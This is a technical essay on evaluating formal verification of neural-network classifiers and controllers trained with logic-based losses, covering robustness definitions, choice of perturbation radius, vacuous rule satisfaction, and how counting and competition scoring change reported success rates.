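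When the input regions are large enough to all contain the same grey image, a network that gives this image a single top class can satisfy the constraint only on images of that class. This limits the satisfaction rate on MNIST to roughly a tenth. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) points out that the limit is one half for two equally common classes. Clipping the regions to valid pixel values doesn't raise the limit, because the grey image is valid.

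Full compliance can become impossible well below ε = 0.5. Two balls overlap as soon as ε reaches half the distance between their centres, so the closest pair of images with different labels sets the limit. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives this half-distance as 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10. When ε is below this value, some classifier is perfectly robust on the given data, and the paper proves that a two-layer network of a special type is enough. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 0.212, while the usual ε is 0.031.

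Overlapping balls do not explain QLL's 46.0% for classification robustness on MNIST, because ε = 0.2 is far below 0.369. A small network may still be unable to represent a perfectly robust classifier.

The limit depends on the property. It doesn't apply to strong classification robustness on raw scores, because a network can give all ten classes a high score on the grey image. The 2024 comparison could therefore use ε = 0.4 without contradiction. Casadio and colleagues note more generally that properties which forbid a change of class assume that the data lie away from class boundaries.

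### Choosing which ε to verify

The simplest choice is to verify at the training ε, as Casadio and colleagues did with 0.1. This tests the networks on the task they were trained for, but a network can overfit to the training ε. Risse and colleagues found that for one training method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curve changed slope at about the training ε. They suggest that training may move the decision boundaries just beyond that distance. A single result at the training ε could then be high even if compliance drops sharply at a slightly larger ε. Neither comparison of logics verified above the training ε, so we don't know how their networks behave there.

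A smaller ε is attractive because it can make proofs easier. Suppose a unit's input is 0.3 for the original image and can change by at most 4ε. At ε = 0.05, the input stays between 0.1 and 0.5, so the unit is always on. At ε = 0.1, it can range from −0.1 to 0.7, and the verifier may have to check both the on and off states. Ten such units give up to 1,024 combinations of states.

This argument works well for networks that mostly comply. In all four combinations in the table above, DL2 had fewer unknown cases at the smaller ε, for example 8.8% instead of 36.6% for clothing/footwear. The baseline had more unknown cases at the smaller ε in three of the four. Its unknown share for clothing/footwear was 12.4% at 0.05 and 1.8% at 0.1, because violations are easier to find in a large region. The largest region isn't always the hardest for DL2 either. In the 2024 comparison, its timeouts peaked at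 ε = 0.3, below the maximum of 0.4. Shrinking the region also weakens the guarantee, so a proof at 0.05 is of little use to someone who expects changes of 0.1.

Verifying at several values of ε shows much more than verifying at one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting an attack's success rate against ε until it reaches 100%, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats such a curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness. An exercise in Vehicle's tutorial applies the same idea to proofs, with a table of success rates for 500 images at several values of ε.

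Testing several values of ε does not always require a query for each one, because a proof or counterexample at one value also settles others for the same image. With five values, a search can start at the middle one and move up after a proof or down after a counterexample. If no query times out, this takes at most three queries per image, so the 2024 comparison would have needed at most 4,500 queries instead of 7,500.

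Researchers can take this further and search for the largest proved ε for each image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search of this kind with attacks, to find the smallest ε at which they succeed. In a PhD thesis, Wu developed algorithms to compute the maximum safe radius, the verification counterpart. For the original toy network, a search between 0 and 0.5 would go as follows:

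- 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625: refuted
- 0.03125 and 0.046875: proved
- 0.0546875: refuted.

After six queries, the search has narrowed the radius to between 0.047 and 0.055 (the true value is 0.05). A seventh would narrow the range to less than 0.004. With a 30-second limit, seven queries for each of 500 images take at most about 29 hours per network, compared with about four hours for a single ε. The search can also use the distance to each counterexample to lower the upper limit. If a query at 0.25 returns a violation at a distance of 0.07, the upper limit drops to 0.07.

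Timeouts leave a wider range for some images, from the largest proved ε to the smallest refuted one. Both ends are worth reporting because they give limits on the satisfaction rate at every ε, including values that the researchers did not choose in advance. At 0.1, for example, the lower limit is the share of images whose largest proved ε is at least 0.1, and the upper limit is the share that were not refuted at 0.1 or below.

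Averaging the radii would lose most of this information. The mean radius equals the area under the curve s(ε), so networks with very different curves can have the same mean. For example, the mean is 0.1 both for a network where every image has a radius of 0.1 and for one where half the images have a radius of 0.02 and half have 0.18. At ε = 0.05, the success rate is 100% for the first network and 50% for the second, while at ε = 0.15 it is 0% for the first and 50% for the second.

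## Whether the verified property is the one that was wanted

A proof also depends on what the query requires of the outputs inside the region. Researchers use "robustness" for at least four different requirements on image classifiers, and the same network can satisfy one on every test image and another on none.

### Four definitions of robustness

Let f(x) be the network's scores for an image x, one per class, and let c be the correct class. Each definition has to hold for every x' in the ε-ball around x:

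- Classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score, so f_c(x') ≥ f_i(x') for every class i.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of the correct class is at least a fixed threshold η, so f_c(x') ≥ η.
- Standard robustness: the scores change by at most δ, so ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the scores change by at most L times the change in the input, so ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x' − x‖.

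Classification robustness and strong classification robustness refer to the correct label. Standard and Lipschitz robustness compare the network's output with its own output on the original image, so a network that is consistently wrong can pass. A network that gave the same scores to every image would satisfy standard and Lipschitz robustness everywhere, but would satisfy classification robustness on only about a tenth of a balanced ten-class dataset.

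Casadio and colleagues worked out which definitions of robustness imply which others. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because no point in the ball is further than ε from the original. The converse fails, since standard robustness allows the whole change δ to happen over a tiny distance.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and the threshold η is above 0.5, because only one class can have more than half the probability. With η = 0.3, the correct class could pass with 0.4 while another class wins with 0.5. Classification robustness does not imply strong classification robustness, since the correct class can win with 0.4 against 0.35 and 0.25 and still be below a threshold of 0.52.

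Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. Suppose a network gives an ambiguous digit a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small perturbation lowers this to 49% and the predicted class changes to 9, classification robustness fails even though the output has hardly moved. If the perturbation raises it to 91%, the class stays the same, but standard robustness fails for any δ below 0.4. The definitions agree more often on clear images. If the correct class's probability exceeds every other class's by more than 2δ on the original image, standard robustness implies classification robustness, because the correct class can lose at most δ and any other class can gain at most δ.

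### One network, three success rates

Casadio and colleagues showed early on how much the choice of property matters. They trained small networks with 30 hidden units on Fashion-MNIST and on ten classes of German traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained one network without a logic loss and the others with a DL2 loss for strong classification robustness, standard robustness or Lipschitz robustness. They then ran Marabou on 200 test images with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

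| Dataset | Property verified | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fashion-MNIST | Classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
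| Traffic signs | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a network trained for standard robustness beats the baseline by 65.3 points on that property, but by 0.5 points, or one image in 200, on classification robustness. The gain from Lipschitz training is 99.5, 32.5 or 0 points, depending on which property a paper reports.

The Lipschitz network can reach 100% on standard robustness and 0% on Lipschitz robustness because the two bounds are far apart. At the edge of the ball, L = 10 allows the scores to change by only 10 · 0.1 = 1, while the standard-robustness query allows 10. A score that rises by 50 per unit of distance changes by 5 from the center to the edge, which satisfies standard robustness but violates Lipschitz robustness. This gap also complicates the advice that Casadio and colleagues draw from the table, to train for the stronger property in order to verify the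 weaker one. The Lipschitz network had a target ten times as strict as the network trained for standard robustness. Training another network for standard robustness with δ = 1, and verifying it with δ = 10, would show whether the form of the property matters or only the tighter bound.

The 0% scores for Lipschitz robustness may simply result from how the verification query was encoded. At x' = x both sides of the inequality are 0, so the original image satisfies the property with equality. A violation requires one side to be strictly greater. If the query used "greater than or equal to" instead, the original image would count as a counterexample and every network would score 0%. Casadio and colleagues don't describe their encoding, so this is only a possibility. They did find that a larger Fashion-MNIST network with the same training had some resistance to attacks on Lipschitz robustness.

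The scale of the outputs also affects standard robustness, because these networks output raw scores between −100 and 100, not probabilities. Dividing all the scores by 100 would leave the predicted classes unchanged, but a change of 10 would become a change of 0.1. A network can therefore improve on standard robustness just by producing smaller scores, which may account for part of Lipschitz training's 100%. Smaller scores can't explain its 34.0% for classification robustness, because that property depends only on the order of the scores.

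The networks trained for strong classification robustness do little better than the baseline, and the table has no row for the property they were trained on. Casadio and colleagues interpret the small improvement as a stronger property helping with a weaker one. But the improvement is only one image on each dataset, and the stronger property implies the weaker one only if the network's outputs are probabilities. When outputs range from −100 to 100, knowing that a class scores above 0.52 is very little help in determining which class wins.

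Casadio and colleagues state neither a time limit nor a rule for unresolved cases. Every figure in the table except 65.8% is a multiple of 0.5, as expected with 200 images. 65.8% fits 131 out of 199, so they may have left out one unresolved image, or the figure may be a misprint. One missing image would hardly matter, but without a stated rule, readers cannot tell how many of the low figures come from counterexamples and how many from timeouts.

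### When the tool decides the property

Classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j). The original form of strong classification robustness puts a threshold on the probability of the correct class. Flinkow and colleagues (2024) could not verify this form in their comparison because Marabou's main solver doesn't support softmax. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Marabou 2.0* that the solver's complete search handles linear and piecewise-linear conditions, such as ReLU units, but can only approximate most other functions. Flinkow and colleagues therefore required the raw score of the correct class to be at least 3.0, in both training and verification.

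A raw score of 3.0 has no fixed meaning. It corresponds to a probability of 69% if the other nine scores are 0, but if one of the others is 6, the probability is below 5% and the network predicts the wrong class. Adding 100 to all ten scores would not change any probability or prediction, and therefore not the ordinary loss, but the network would then satisfy the property almost everywhere.

High scores for every class can't explain the baseline's constraint security at ε = 0.4, but they may explain its proofs at ε = 0.1. There, Marabou proved the property for 195 of 500 images, even though the network wasn't trained to resist perturbations. The stricter version, with ten queries per image, would prevent a network from passing this way by also putting an upper limit on the other nine scores.

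The baseline results in the 2026 study show how much easier the raw-score property is. The baseline has no logic loss, so its networks should be the same whichever property is verified. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, Flinkow and colleagues report a proved share of 41.0% for strong classification robustness and 0.0% for classification robustness, with only 0.4% unknown. For about 40% of the images, the correct class keeps a score above the threshold of 0.6 throughout the ball, but another class can still overtake it. The study's thresholds, 0.6 and 0.7, apply to raw scores, although they look like probabilities. Flinkow and colleagues say that the "strong" property is the weaker notion here because it does not prevent label changes.

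The choice also affects how the logics compare. The next table gives the proved shares on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, with each network tested on the property it was trained for.

| Logic | Strong classification robustness (%) | Classification robustness (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| STL | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| QLL | 99.0 | 23.2 |

A study that used only the first property would report a tie between signal temporal logic (STL) and QLL, both close to perfect. They tie because the property is a single comparison, without "and" or "or", and the two logics translate comparisons in the same way. On classification robustness, which joins several comparisons with "and", only networks trained with QLL have any proofs.

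Marabou could also have verified classification robustness in 2024. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier can compare the raw scores directly. Earlier studies avoided the property in training because "the class with the highest score" is not differentiable, but the 2026 study writes it as a list of comparisons.

Linear conditions can settle many cases of the original probability threshold. If the correct class's score exceeds each of the nine others by at least m, its probability is at least 1/(1 + 9 · exp(−m)), which reaches 0.52 at m = 2.28. If any other class's score comes within 0.08 of the correct class's score, the correct class's probability is below 0.52. A verifier could therefore prove the property by showing that every lead stays above 2.28 throughout the ball, and refute it by finding a point where some lead is below 0.08. Cases in between would remain undecided,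 but the result would be about probabilities, and adding a constant to all the scores would not affect it.

Flinkow and colleagues also ruled out standard robustness in 2024, saying that it compares two runs of the network and that their tools could not verify such a property. This obstacle seems avoidable when x is a fixed test image, because researchers can compute the network's output on x beforehand and write those numbers into the query. Casadio and colleagues had already verified standard robustness with Marabou, although on raw scores. The version in the 2024 comparison limits the change in probabilities to 0.1, so softmax would still have been a problem.

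Checking that a property holds for every pair of nearby inputs, and not just around test images, requires comparing two runs of the network. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) extended Marabou to such properties by putting two copies of the network into one query and replacing softmax with linear bounds. Flinkow and colleagues were therefore limited by the available software, not by what verification can do in principle. The extension needs a lot of computation, however, because two copies have twice as many units, which squares the number of possible on-off patterns.

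As a result, the attacks and the proofs in the 2024 comparison measure different things. On MNIST, fuzzy logic had higher constraint security than DL2 for standard robustness, at 93.47% against 80.82%. DL2 had the higher proved share for the raw-score property, on separately trained networks. The second result neither contradicts nor confirms the first.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding its premise

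Athavale and colleagues verify the property that if a network's confidence in its prediction for one input exceeds a chosen level, then all nearby inputs must get the same class. A network whose confidence never reaches that level satisfies this property everywhere, because "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Researchers say that the property then holds vacuously.

Training with a logic loss can steer a network towards this outcome. In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten rules about similar classes. One of them says that if the probability of "cat" is at least 0.1, then "dog" must be at least as probable as "frog". These are some of the results, in percent:

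| Logic | Prediction accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 62.83 | 36.96 |
| DL2 | 65.54 | 61.69 |
| Gödel | 58.94 | 86.08 |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.66 | 97.07 |
| Reichenbach | 13.06 | 13.25 |

Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic, has by far the best constraint security, at 97.07%, but its accuracy is not far above guessing. The security figure comes from attacks rather than proofs, and it may overstate compliance with the constraint because the Łukasiewicz loss is flat wherever the conclusion is at least as true as the premise, so the attack has no gradient to follow there.

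A verifier would not have caught the underlying problem. Suppose a network gives every image a 91% probability of being a frog and 1% for each of the other nine classes. Nine of the ten rules hold because their premises are false. The tenth requires a frog to be at least as similar to a ship as to a truck, and it holds because the network gives ship and truck equal probabilities. The network satisfies all ten rules on every possible input, so a proved share of 100% would be correct, but its accuracy is 10%.

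DL2's treatment of "or" can favour making a rule's premise false over making its conclusion true. DL2 rewrites "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and multiplies the two losses. Suppose the rule is "if 'cat' scores above 0.1, then 'dog' scores at least as high as 'frog'", and a cat picture gets 0.3 for "cat", 0.05 for "dog" and 0.55 for "frog". The loss for "not P" is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, the loss for Q is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5, and the product is 0.1. Lowering "cat" by 0.01 reduces the product by 0.005, while lowering "frog" by 0.01 reduces it by only 0.002. The gradient is larger for whichever side is closer to being satisfied, so here it most strongly lowers the network's confidence in the correct label, "cat".

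When an image has a label, the ordinary loss penalises a network that satisfies a rule by misclassifying the image, which may be why DL2 kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without labels, this penalty is weaker. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the labels from all the 6s in a set of handwritten digits and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when turned upside down. Existing methods such as DL2 tended to satisfy the rule by no longer recognising the rotated images as 9s. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) likewise describes the problem as particularly serious when rules provide most of the supervision.

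Li and colleagues address this by giving each side of an "or" its own weight and learning the weights during training, so that the loss can favour the conclusion for some images and the negated premise for others. On the digits this brought accuracy to 98.8%, comparable to training with all the labels. But labels don't always prevent the problem. The CIFAR-10 networks had labels and trained for ten passes through the data before the logic loss was added, yet with five of the eight logics they still ended below 19% accuracy.

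### Checks that expose an empty success

Prediction accuracy is the easiest check, and it is enough on CIFAR-10, but it can also miss the problem completely. Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a two-part rule about even and odd digits. Under the first part, if the even digits together get a probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the correct one must together get at least three times as much as all the odd digits combined. The second part swaps even and odd. With four of the logics, constraint security rose from the baseline's 25.18% to more than 99.5%, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the baseline's 91.43%.

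These networks can be recognized by how often each premise is false. MNIST has about as many even digits as odd ones, so each premise should be false roughly half the time. For the baseline, the two premises were false 62.75% and 55.54% of the time. For the four logics with the best constraint security, one premise was never false and the other was always false. Each of these networks gave the same group, even or odd, at least 60% of the probability on every image. A picture of a 7 could get 0.2 for "7" and 0.16 for each of the five even digits. The prediction would be right and the rule would hold, but the network would rate the digit as 80% likely to be even.

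Researchers can apply the same check to proofs by having the verifier test whether the rule's premise is false throughout the region. If it is, the proof is vacuous there, and the case belongs in a separate column. Sometimes the data alone make a rule vacuous, as with the trousers and bags in the clothing/footwear property. If these make up 19 of 100 images, leaving them out lowers DL2's proved share at ε = 0.1 from 31.0% to 14.8%, but QLL's only from 97.4% to 96.8%.

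Measuring how often a premise is true is also an incomplete check, because the premise can be true for half the images but the wrong half. Comparing the premise with the label for each image is better.

Verifying a second property that played no part in training can also be informative, as the dice experiments show. A picture of a die shows three faces, one from each pair of opposite faces. A network that predicts no faces at all satisfies the rule "never predict two opposite faces" but fails the rule "predict exactly one face of each pair". At ε = 4/255 in the 2026 study, QLL's proved share was 69.7% for the first rule, 57.3 points above the baseline, and 14.7% for the second, 8.5 points above the baseline. The networks were again trained for the rule being verified.

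In March 2026, Flinkow and Monahan reported 100% for their new logic at two of the three values of ε, but this also concerns the looser rule. The network's prediction accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 85.8% for the baseline, so it did not stop predicting faces altogether. It may still drop a face on some perturbed images, and verifying the exactly-one rule on the same network would show how often.

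The second property has to be one that a network using the suspected shortcut would fail. A network that gives every image the same scores satisfies both Lipschitz robustness and standard robustness, so if it was trained for the first, verifying the second would not expose the shortcut. Classification robustness would expose it, and rescaling the scores or adding a constant to all of them does not change whether a network satisfies that property. Classification robustness is strict on ambiguous images, but it is a sensible second test for anyone who will act on the predicted class.

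## Counting samples, queries, properties and networks

Even when the property, region and verifier are fixed, the same verification results can produce very different success rates, depending on whether researchers count queries, images, properties or networks.

### From queries to images

Many properties need several queries per image. For classification robustness on MNIST, the correct class has to beat nine others, and a verifier that accepts only one set of inequalities at a time needs a separate query for each. The answers combine like this:

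- If the verifier proves every query, the image counts as proved.
- If it refutes at least one query, the image counts as refuted.
- Otherwise the image is unresolved.

Suppose each image needs ten queries, and the verifier proves each query independently with probability 0.95. It then proves 95% of the queries but only 59.9% (0.95¹⁰) of the images. If it refutes 2% of the queries and leaves the other 3% unresolved, it refutes 18.3% of the images and leaves 21.8% unresolved.

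Real queries are not independent, because an image close to a class boundary tends to fail several at once. Suppose a verifier proves 95% of 1,000 queries about 100 images, leaving 50 unproved. It proves 50% of the images if those 50 queries all concern different images, but 95% if they concern the same five. The share of queries proved therefore doesn't determine the share of images proved.

The success rate can be high when counted by query even if no image is verified. Suppose small changes to each image can make the network misclassify it as exactly one of the nine wrong classes. The verifier then proves eight of the nine queries for each image, which gives a success rate of 88.9% by query and 0% by image.

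The number of queries also depends on the software. In the format described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, one instance lists all the wrong classes as alternatives, so an image that needs nine queries elsewhere needs only one instance. Researchers may also skip an image's remaining queries after the first refutation, which lowers the total number of queries without changing the image's result.

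In the 2024 comparison of logics, each image needed one query, so the numbers of images and queries are equal. Flinkow and colleagues say the drawback of the stricter property is that it needs ten queries per image, which would have raised their total from 7,500 to 75,000. The stricter property would probably have lowered the success rates too. At ε = 0.1, Marabou proved the existing condition for 99.0% of the images with the DL2 network. If ten conditions each held independently at that rate, all ten would hold for only 90.4% of the images.

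### Properties that cover a whole domain

Verification success can be reported as a percentage of images when each image has its own region, because a network can satisfy the property around some images and not others. Other properties do not refer to any data point. For example, "whenever the drone is far above its intended path, the controller must pitch it down" covers every such input at once. A network either satisfies this property or doesn't, and one counterexample refutes it. A percentage for such properties has to count something else, such as properties or separately trained networks.

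The experiments on the gliding drone show how easily readers can mistake a percentage of sampled points for a degree of success on such a property. Flinkow and colleagues trained controllers to output at most 0.187, which pitches the drone up, whenever the drone is above and close to its path, pitching down quickly and moving fast. They report a constraint security of 95.31% with DL2, 92.19% with fuzzy logic and 0% for the baseline.

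These figures come from attacks on one box of inputs per test point. The researchers don't give the size of the test set, but it was probably 64, because every percentage in their drone results is a multiple of 1/64. For example, 95.31% is 61/64 and 92.19% is 59/64.

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the earlier work includes no verification experiments. But the attack results are enough to tell whether these two networks satisfy the property. If there were 64 boxes, the attack found violations in three of them for the DL2 network, which has a security of 95.31%, and in five for the fuzzy logic network, so neither network satisfies the property in every box.

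The boxes only approximate the intended rule. Whether the drone is above its path depends on its horizontal and vertical positions together, but a box needs a constant bound for each. Flinkow and colleagues use the test point's horizontal position to bound the vertical one. Their formula doesn't constrain the horizontal position inside the box, so the box can contain points far from the path, where a violation would not break the original rule.

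Another printed bound can't be right because no input could satisfy it. It requires a forward velocity of at most −0.3, but the listed range is 0.97 to 3.49. Kessler and colleagues apply the bound to the other velocity component, which is probably what both teams intended.

Kessler and colleagues used Marabou to check the original rule, with the two positions properly linked, and report that it held for every network they tested, including one with ordinary training. They describe networks with hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 units, compared with 64 and 32 in the earlier work, so these proofs do not appear to cover the networks behind the 95.31% and 92.19% figures. The proofs also show no benefit from the logic loss, because the network with ordinary training passed too.

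In their March 2026 slides, Flinkow and Monahan repeat the two security figures without a proof result and cite the case study by Kessler and colleagues. That case study contains proofs of the rule for other networks, but not the 95.31% figure.

### Measuring partial compliance

A yes-or-no result gives no credit to a network that violates a property on a smaller part of the domain than before. One remedy is to put an adjustable threshold into the property and find the value at which the proof succeeds. Kessler and colleagues do this with y*, the drone's distance from its path. A lower threshold is better for these two properties:

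| Property | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DL2 | Gödel logic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least y* above the path: pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| At least y* below the path: pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Kessler and colleagues conclude that the guaranteed region around the path is too wide to be useful. The result may be even weaker than that. In the input ranges that Flinkow and colleagues list, the drone can be at most 41.71 + 4.20 = 45.91 metres above the path and 41.68 − 0.48 = 41.20 metres below it. If Kessler and colleagues used the same ranges, no input is 46 metres above the path or 42 metres below it, so five of the eight successes would be vacuous. Only the successes at the thresholds of 27 and 30 would be real guarantees, and DL2 would have gained nothing over adversarial training.

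Another option is to split the domain into cells, verify each one, and report the proved share of the volume. For example, a network with one input between 0 and 1 might violate its property only between 0.521 and 0.549. The verifier refutes the property for the whole domain. After a split into ten equal cells, it proves the property on nine, so the proved volume is 90%. If the failed cell is split into ten again, the verifier proves the property on seven of the new cells, and the proved volume rises to 97%. The true compliant volume is 97.2%, which the proved volume can approach but never exceed if the verifier is sound.

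The cells have to be weighted by volume. The verifier has now proved 16 of the 19 cells, so a plain count would give 84.2%. This is lower than the 90% before the second split, although the verifier has proved more of the domain.

Splitting works best with few inputs. Cutting each of the drone's six inputs into ten parts gives a million cells, but doing the same to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is impossible.

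Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead estimate the probability that a random input violates the property. If the inputs are spread evenly over the region, this is the violating share of its volume, or one minus the constraint accuracy. Ordinary random sampling rarely finds a violation when this share is tiny, so they approach the violations in stages:

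1. Draw 10,000 random points and score how close each is to a violation.
2. Keep the best tenth, and use the worst score among them as a cut-off.
3. Copy these points until there are 10,000 again, and move the copies at random without letting any fall below the cut-off.
4. Repeat until violations are common among the points.

Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 40% of the points violate the property after seven rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁷ · 0.4, or 4 in 100 million.

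Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties fail and 328 hold. The staged method found counterexamples to all 172, while ten billion ordinary random samples missed eight. It also gave an estimate of zero for all 328 properties that hold.

An estimate of zero indicates only that the probability is below a chosen minimum, so it is not a proof. Webb and colleagues also warn that the measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, who needs just one violation, however small its volume. It is more useful when bad inputs arise by chance, if the random inputs resemble those the network will receive. Volume alone gives equal weight to conditions in which a drone often flies and conditions it never encounters.

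### Pooled and averaged rates

When a study covers several properties and networks, researchers can pool all the instances or calculate a rate for each property and average the rates. These methods can give very different results on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark. In the 2025 competition, properties 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, so the first four properties supplied 180 of the 186 instances, or 97%.

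In the results of Alberti and colleagues, nnenum proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 and refuted 7 and 8. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four properties holds on 40 of the 45 networks. The success rate could then be any of these:

| What is counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instances, pooled | 164 of 186 | 88.2% |
| Properties, averaging their rates | – | 75.6% |
| Networks that satisfy all of properties 1–4 | 25 to 40 of 45 | 55.6–88.9% |
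| Properties that hold on every network tested | 4 of 10 | 40.0% |

The third row is a range because the 20 failures could affect 20 different networks or the same five.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second training method satisfies each of the first four properties on 36 networks and all six of the others. Its pooled rate is 150/186, or 80.6%, below the first method's 88.2%, but its average over properties is 92.0%, above the first method's 75.6%.

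Pooling is reasonable if every instance matters equally, and averaging if every property does. For a safety case, the last row may be the most relevant, because the 45 networks belong to one advisory system and a fault in any one of them could cause a collision. If a paper publishes the counts for each property, readers can choose which measure to use.

Papers that use the same benchmark can count different numbers of cases. Alberti and colleagues test each of the ten properties on one network, so pooling and averaging give the same result. The verifier nnenum proves 80% of these cases, but this figure can't be compared with a pooled rate over 186 instances.

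### "Solved" cases in the verification competition

The competition measures how well tools answer queries, so a refutation counts as a success. Each instance in 2025 earned points as follows:

- 10 for a correct proof
- 10 for a valid counterexample
- 0 for a timeout, an error or an "unknown"
- −150 for a wrong answer.

One wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones. The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, so that a benchmark with 1,000 instances carries no more weight than one with 50. A tool's final score is the sum of its scaled scores over all benchmarks.

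This normalisation affected the 2025 ranking. NNV finished ahead of nnenum, with 796.4 points to 740.3, although it solved 1,101 instances and nnenum solved 1,596. NNV entered 15 benchmarks and nnenum entered 11, and a tool scores no points on a benchmark it doesn't enter.

nnenum moved ahead of NNV, with 740.8 points to 697.3, under an alternative rule that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 0.000001. nnenum solved the same number of instances under both rules, but 19 of NNV's proofs became wrong answers. Each lowered NNV's score by 160 points before normalisation, because NNV lost the 10 points it had earned and received a penalty of 150.

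These rules suit a comparison of verifiers, where finding a bug is as useful as proving there is none. In a comparison of training methods, a counterexample means the network has failed. Applying the competition's points to the 2024 comparison at ε = 0.4 would put the baseline first, with 5,000 points for its 500 refutations, ahead of DL2 with 3,560 and fuzzy logic with 2,930.

A count of "verified" instances may include counterexamples as well as proofs. The competition report lists 2,575 instances as verified for α,β-CROWN, of which 1,493 are proofs and 1,082 are counterexamples.

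Success rates on competition benchmarks are also a poor guide to how often a network complies, because some proposers remove the easy cases. One vision transformer benchmark excludes images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple verifier could already prove. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, the simple verifier proves 400, the attack breaks 300, and a better tool proves 150 of the remaining 300. The tool's success rate on the benchmark is 50%, but the network complies on between 55% and 70% of the 1,000 images.

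### Misclassified inputs

If a network misclassifies an unperturbed image, classification robustness fails for that image, because the ε-ball includes the image itself, which is a counterexample. Researchers can count such images as failures or leave them out of the denominator. If a is the network's accuracy and q is the proved share of correctly classified images, the proved share of all images is a · q.

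Suppose network A classifies 98 of 100 images correctly and the verifier proves the property for 49 of those. Network B classifies 75 correctly and the verifier proves the property for 45 of those. A has the higher verified rate over all images, 49% to 45%, but B has the higher rate over correctly classified images, 60% to 50%. Training with a logic loss often lowers accuracy, so excluding misclassified images can make it look better. The two networks are also then judged on different images.

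Excluding misclassified images is reasonable when testing verifiers, since these cases are trivial to refute. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark, which covers small camera movements, uses networks that classify the original views correctly. For someone choosing a network, the verified share of all images is more informative, because a wrong answer is a failure even on an unaltered input.

Standard robustness does not depend on the correct label, so misclassified images can count as successes. In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues consider this an advantage for training because the ordinary loss already penalises wrong predictions, so the logic loss can target stability. Webb and colleagues likewise define a violation on image classifiers as a change from the network's original prediction.

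These misclassified images can change how two losses compare, as the MNIST results in the 2025 framework study show. For standard robustness, DL2 and fuzzy logic have almost the same constraint security, at 92.38% and 92.18%, but their prediction accuracies are 96.96% and 86.27%. The share of images that are both correctly classified and secure against the attack must therefore be between 89.3% and 92.4% for DL2, and between 78.5% and 86.3% for fuzzy logic, so DL2 is clearly ahead on the combined measure. The same bounds can be calculated for proved shares, but researchers who have the result for each image can count those that are both correct and proved without running more queries.

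## Baselines, model selection and random seeds

Suppose the proved share is 60% for a network trained with a logic loss and 10% for the baseline. The logic may have contributed to the 50-point gap, but so may anything else that differed between the two networks, including the search for violations, the choice among several settings and the random numbers used in training.

### What the baseline leaves out

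In the 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues trained the baseline on the original images only. The other networks also learned from perturbed images, which PGD found with 20 steps from each of two starting points (30 steps and three starting points on the dice). Training on attacked images usually makes a network more robust even with an ordinary loss, so the gap to the baseline has two parts:

gain over the baseline = gain from attacked images + further gain from the logic.

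The missing control is a network trained with the same search budget, ε and loss balancing, but with the ordinary classification loss on the attacked images. Suppose this control reached 60% on the clothing/footwear property at ε = 0.1, where the baseline reaches 19.0% and QLL up to 97.4%. Then 41.0 points of QLL's gain would come from the attacked images and 37.4 from the logic. The drone case study by Kessler and colleagues did include adversarially trained networks, and DL2 did no better than those networks on either threshold.

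For classification robustness, the control would be very close to QLL itself. By the study's definitions, the QLL loss for "the correct class c scores at least as high as every class i" is

(1/p) · log Σ exp(p · (f_i − f_c)), summed over all ten classes.

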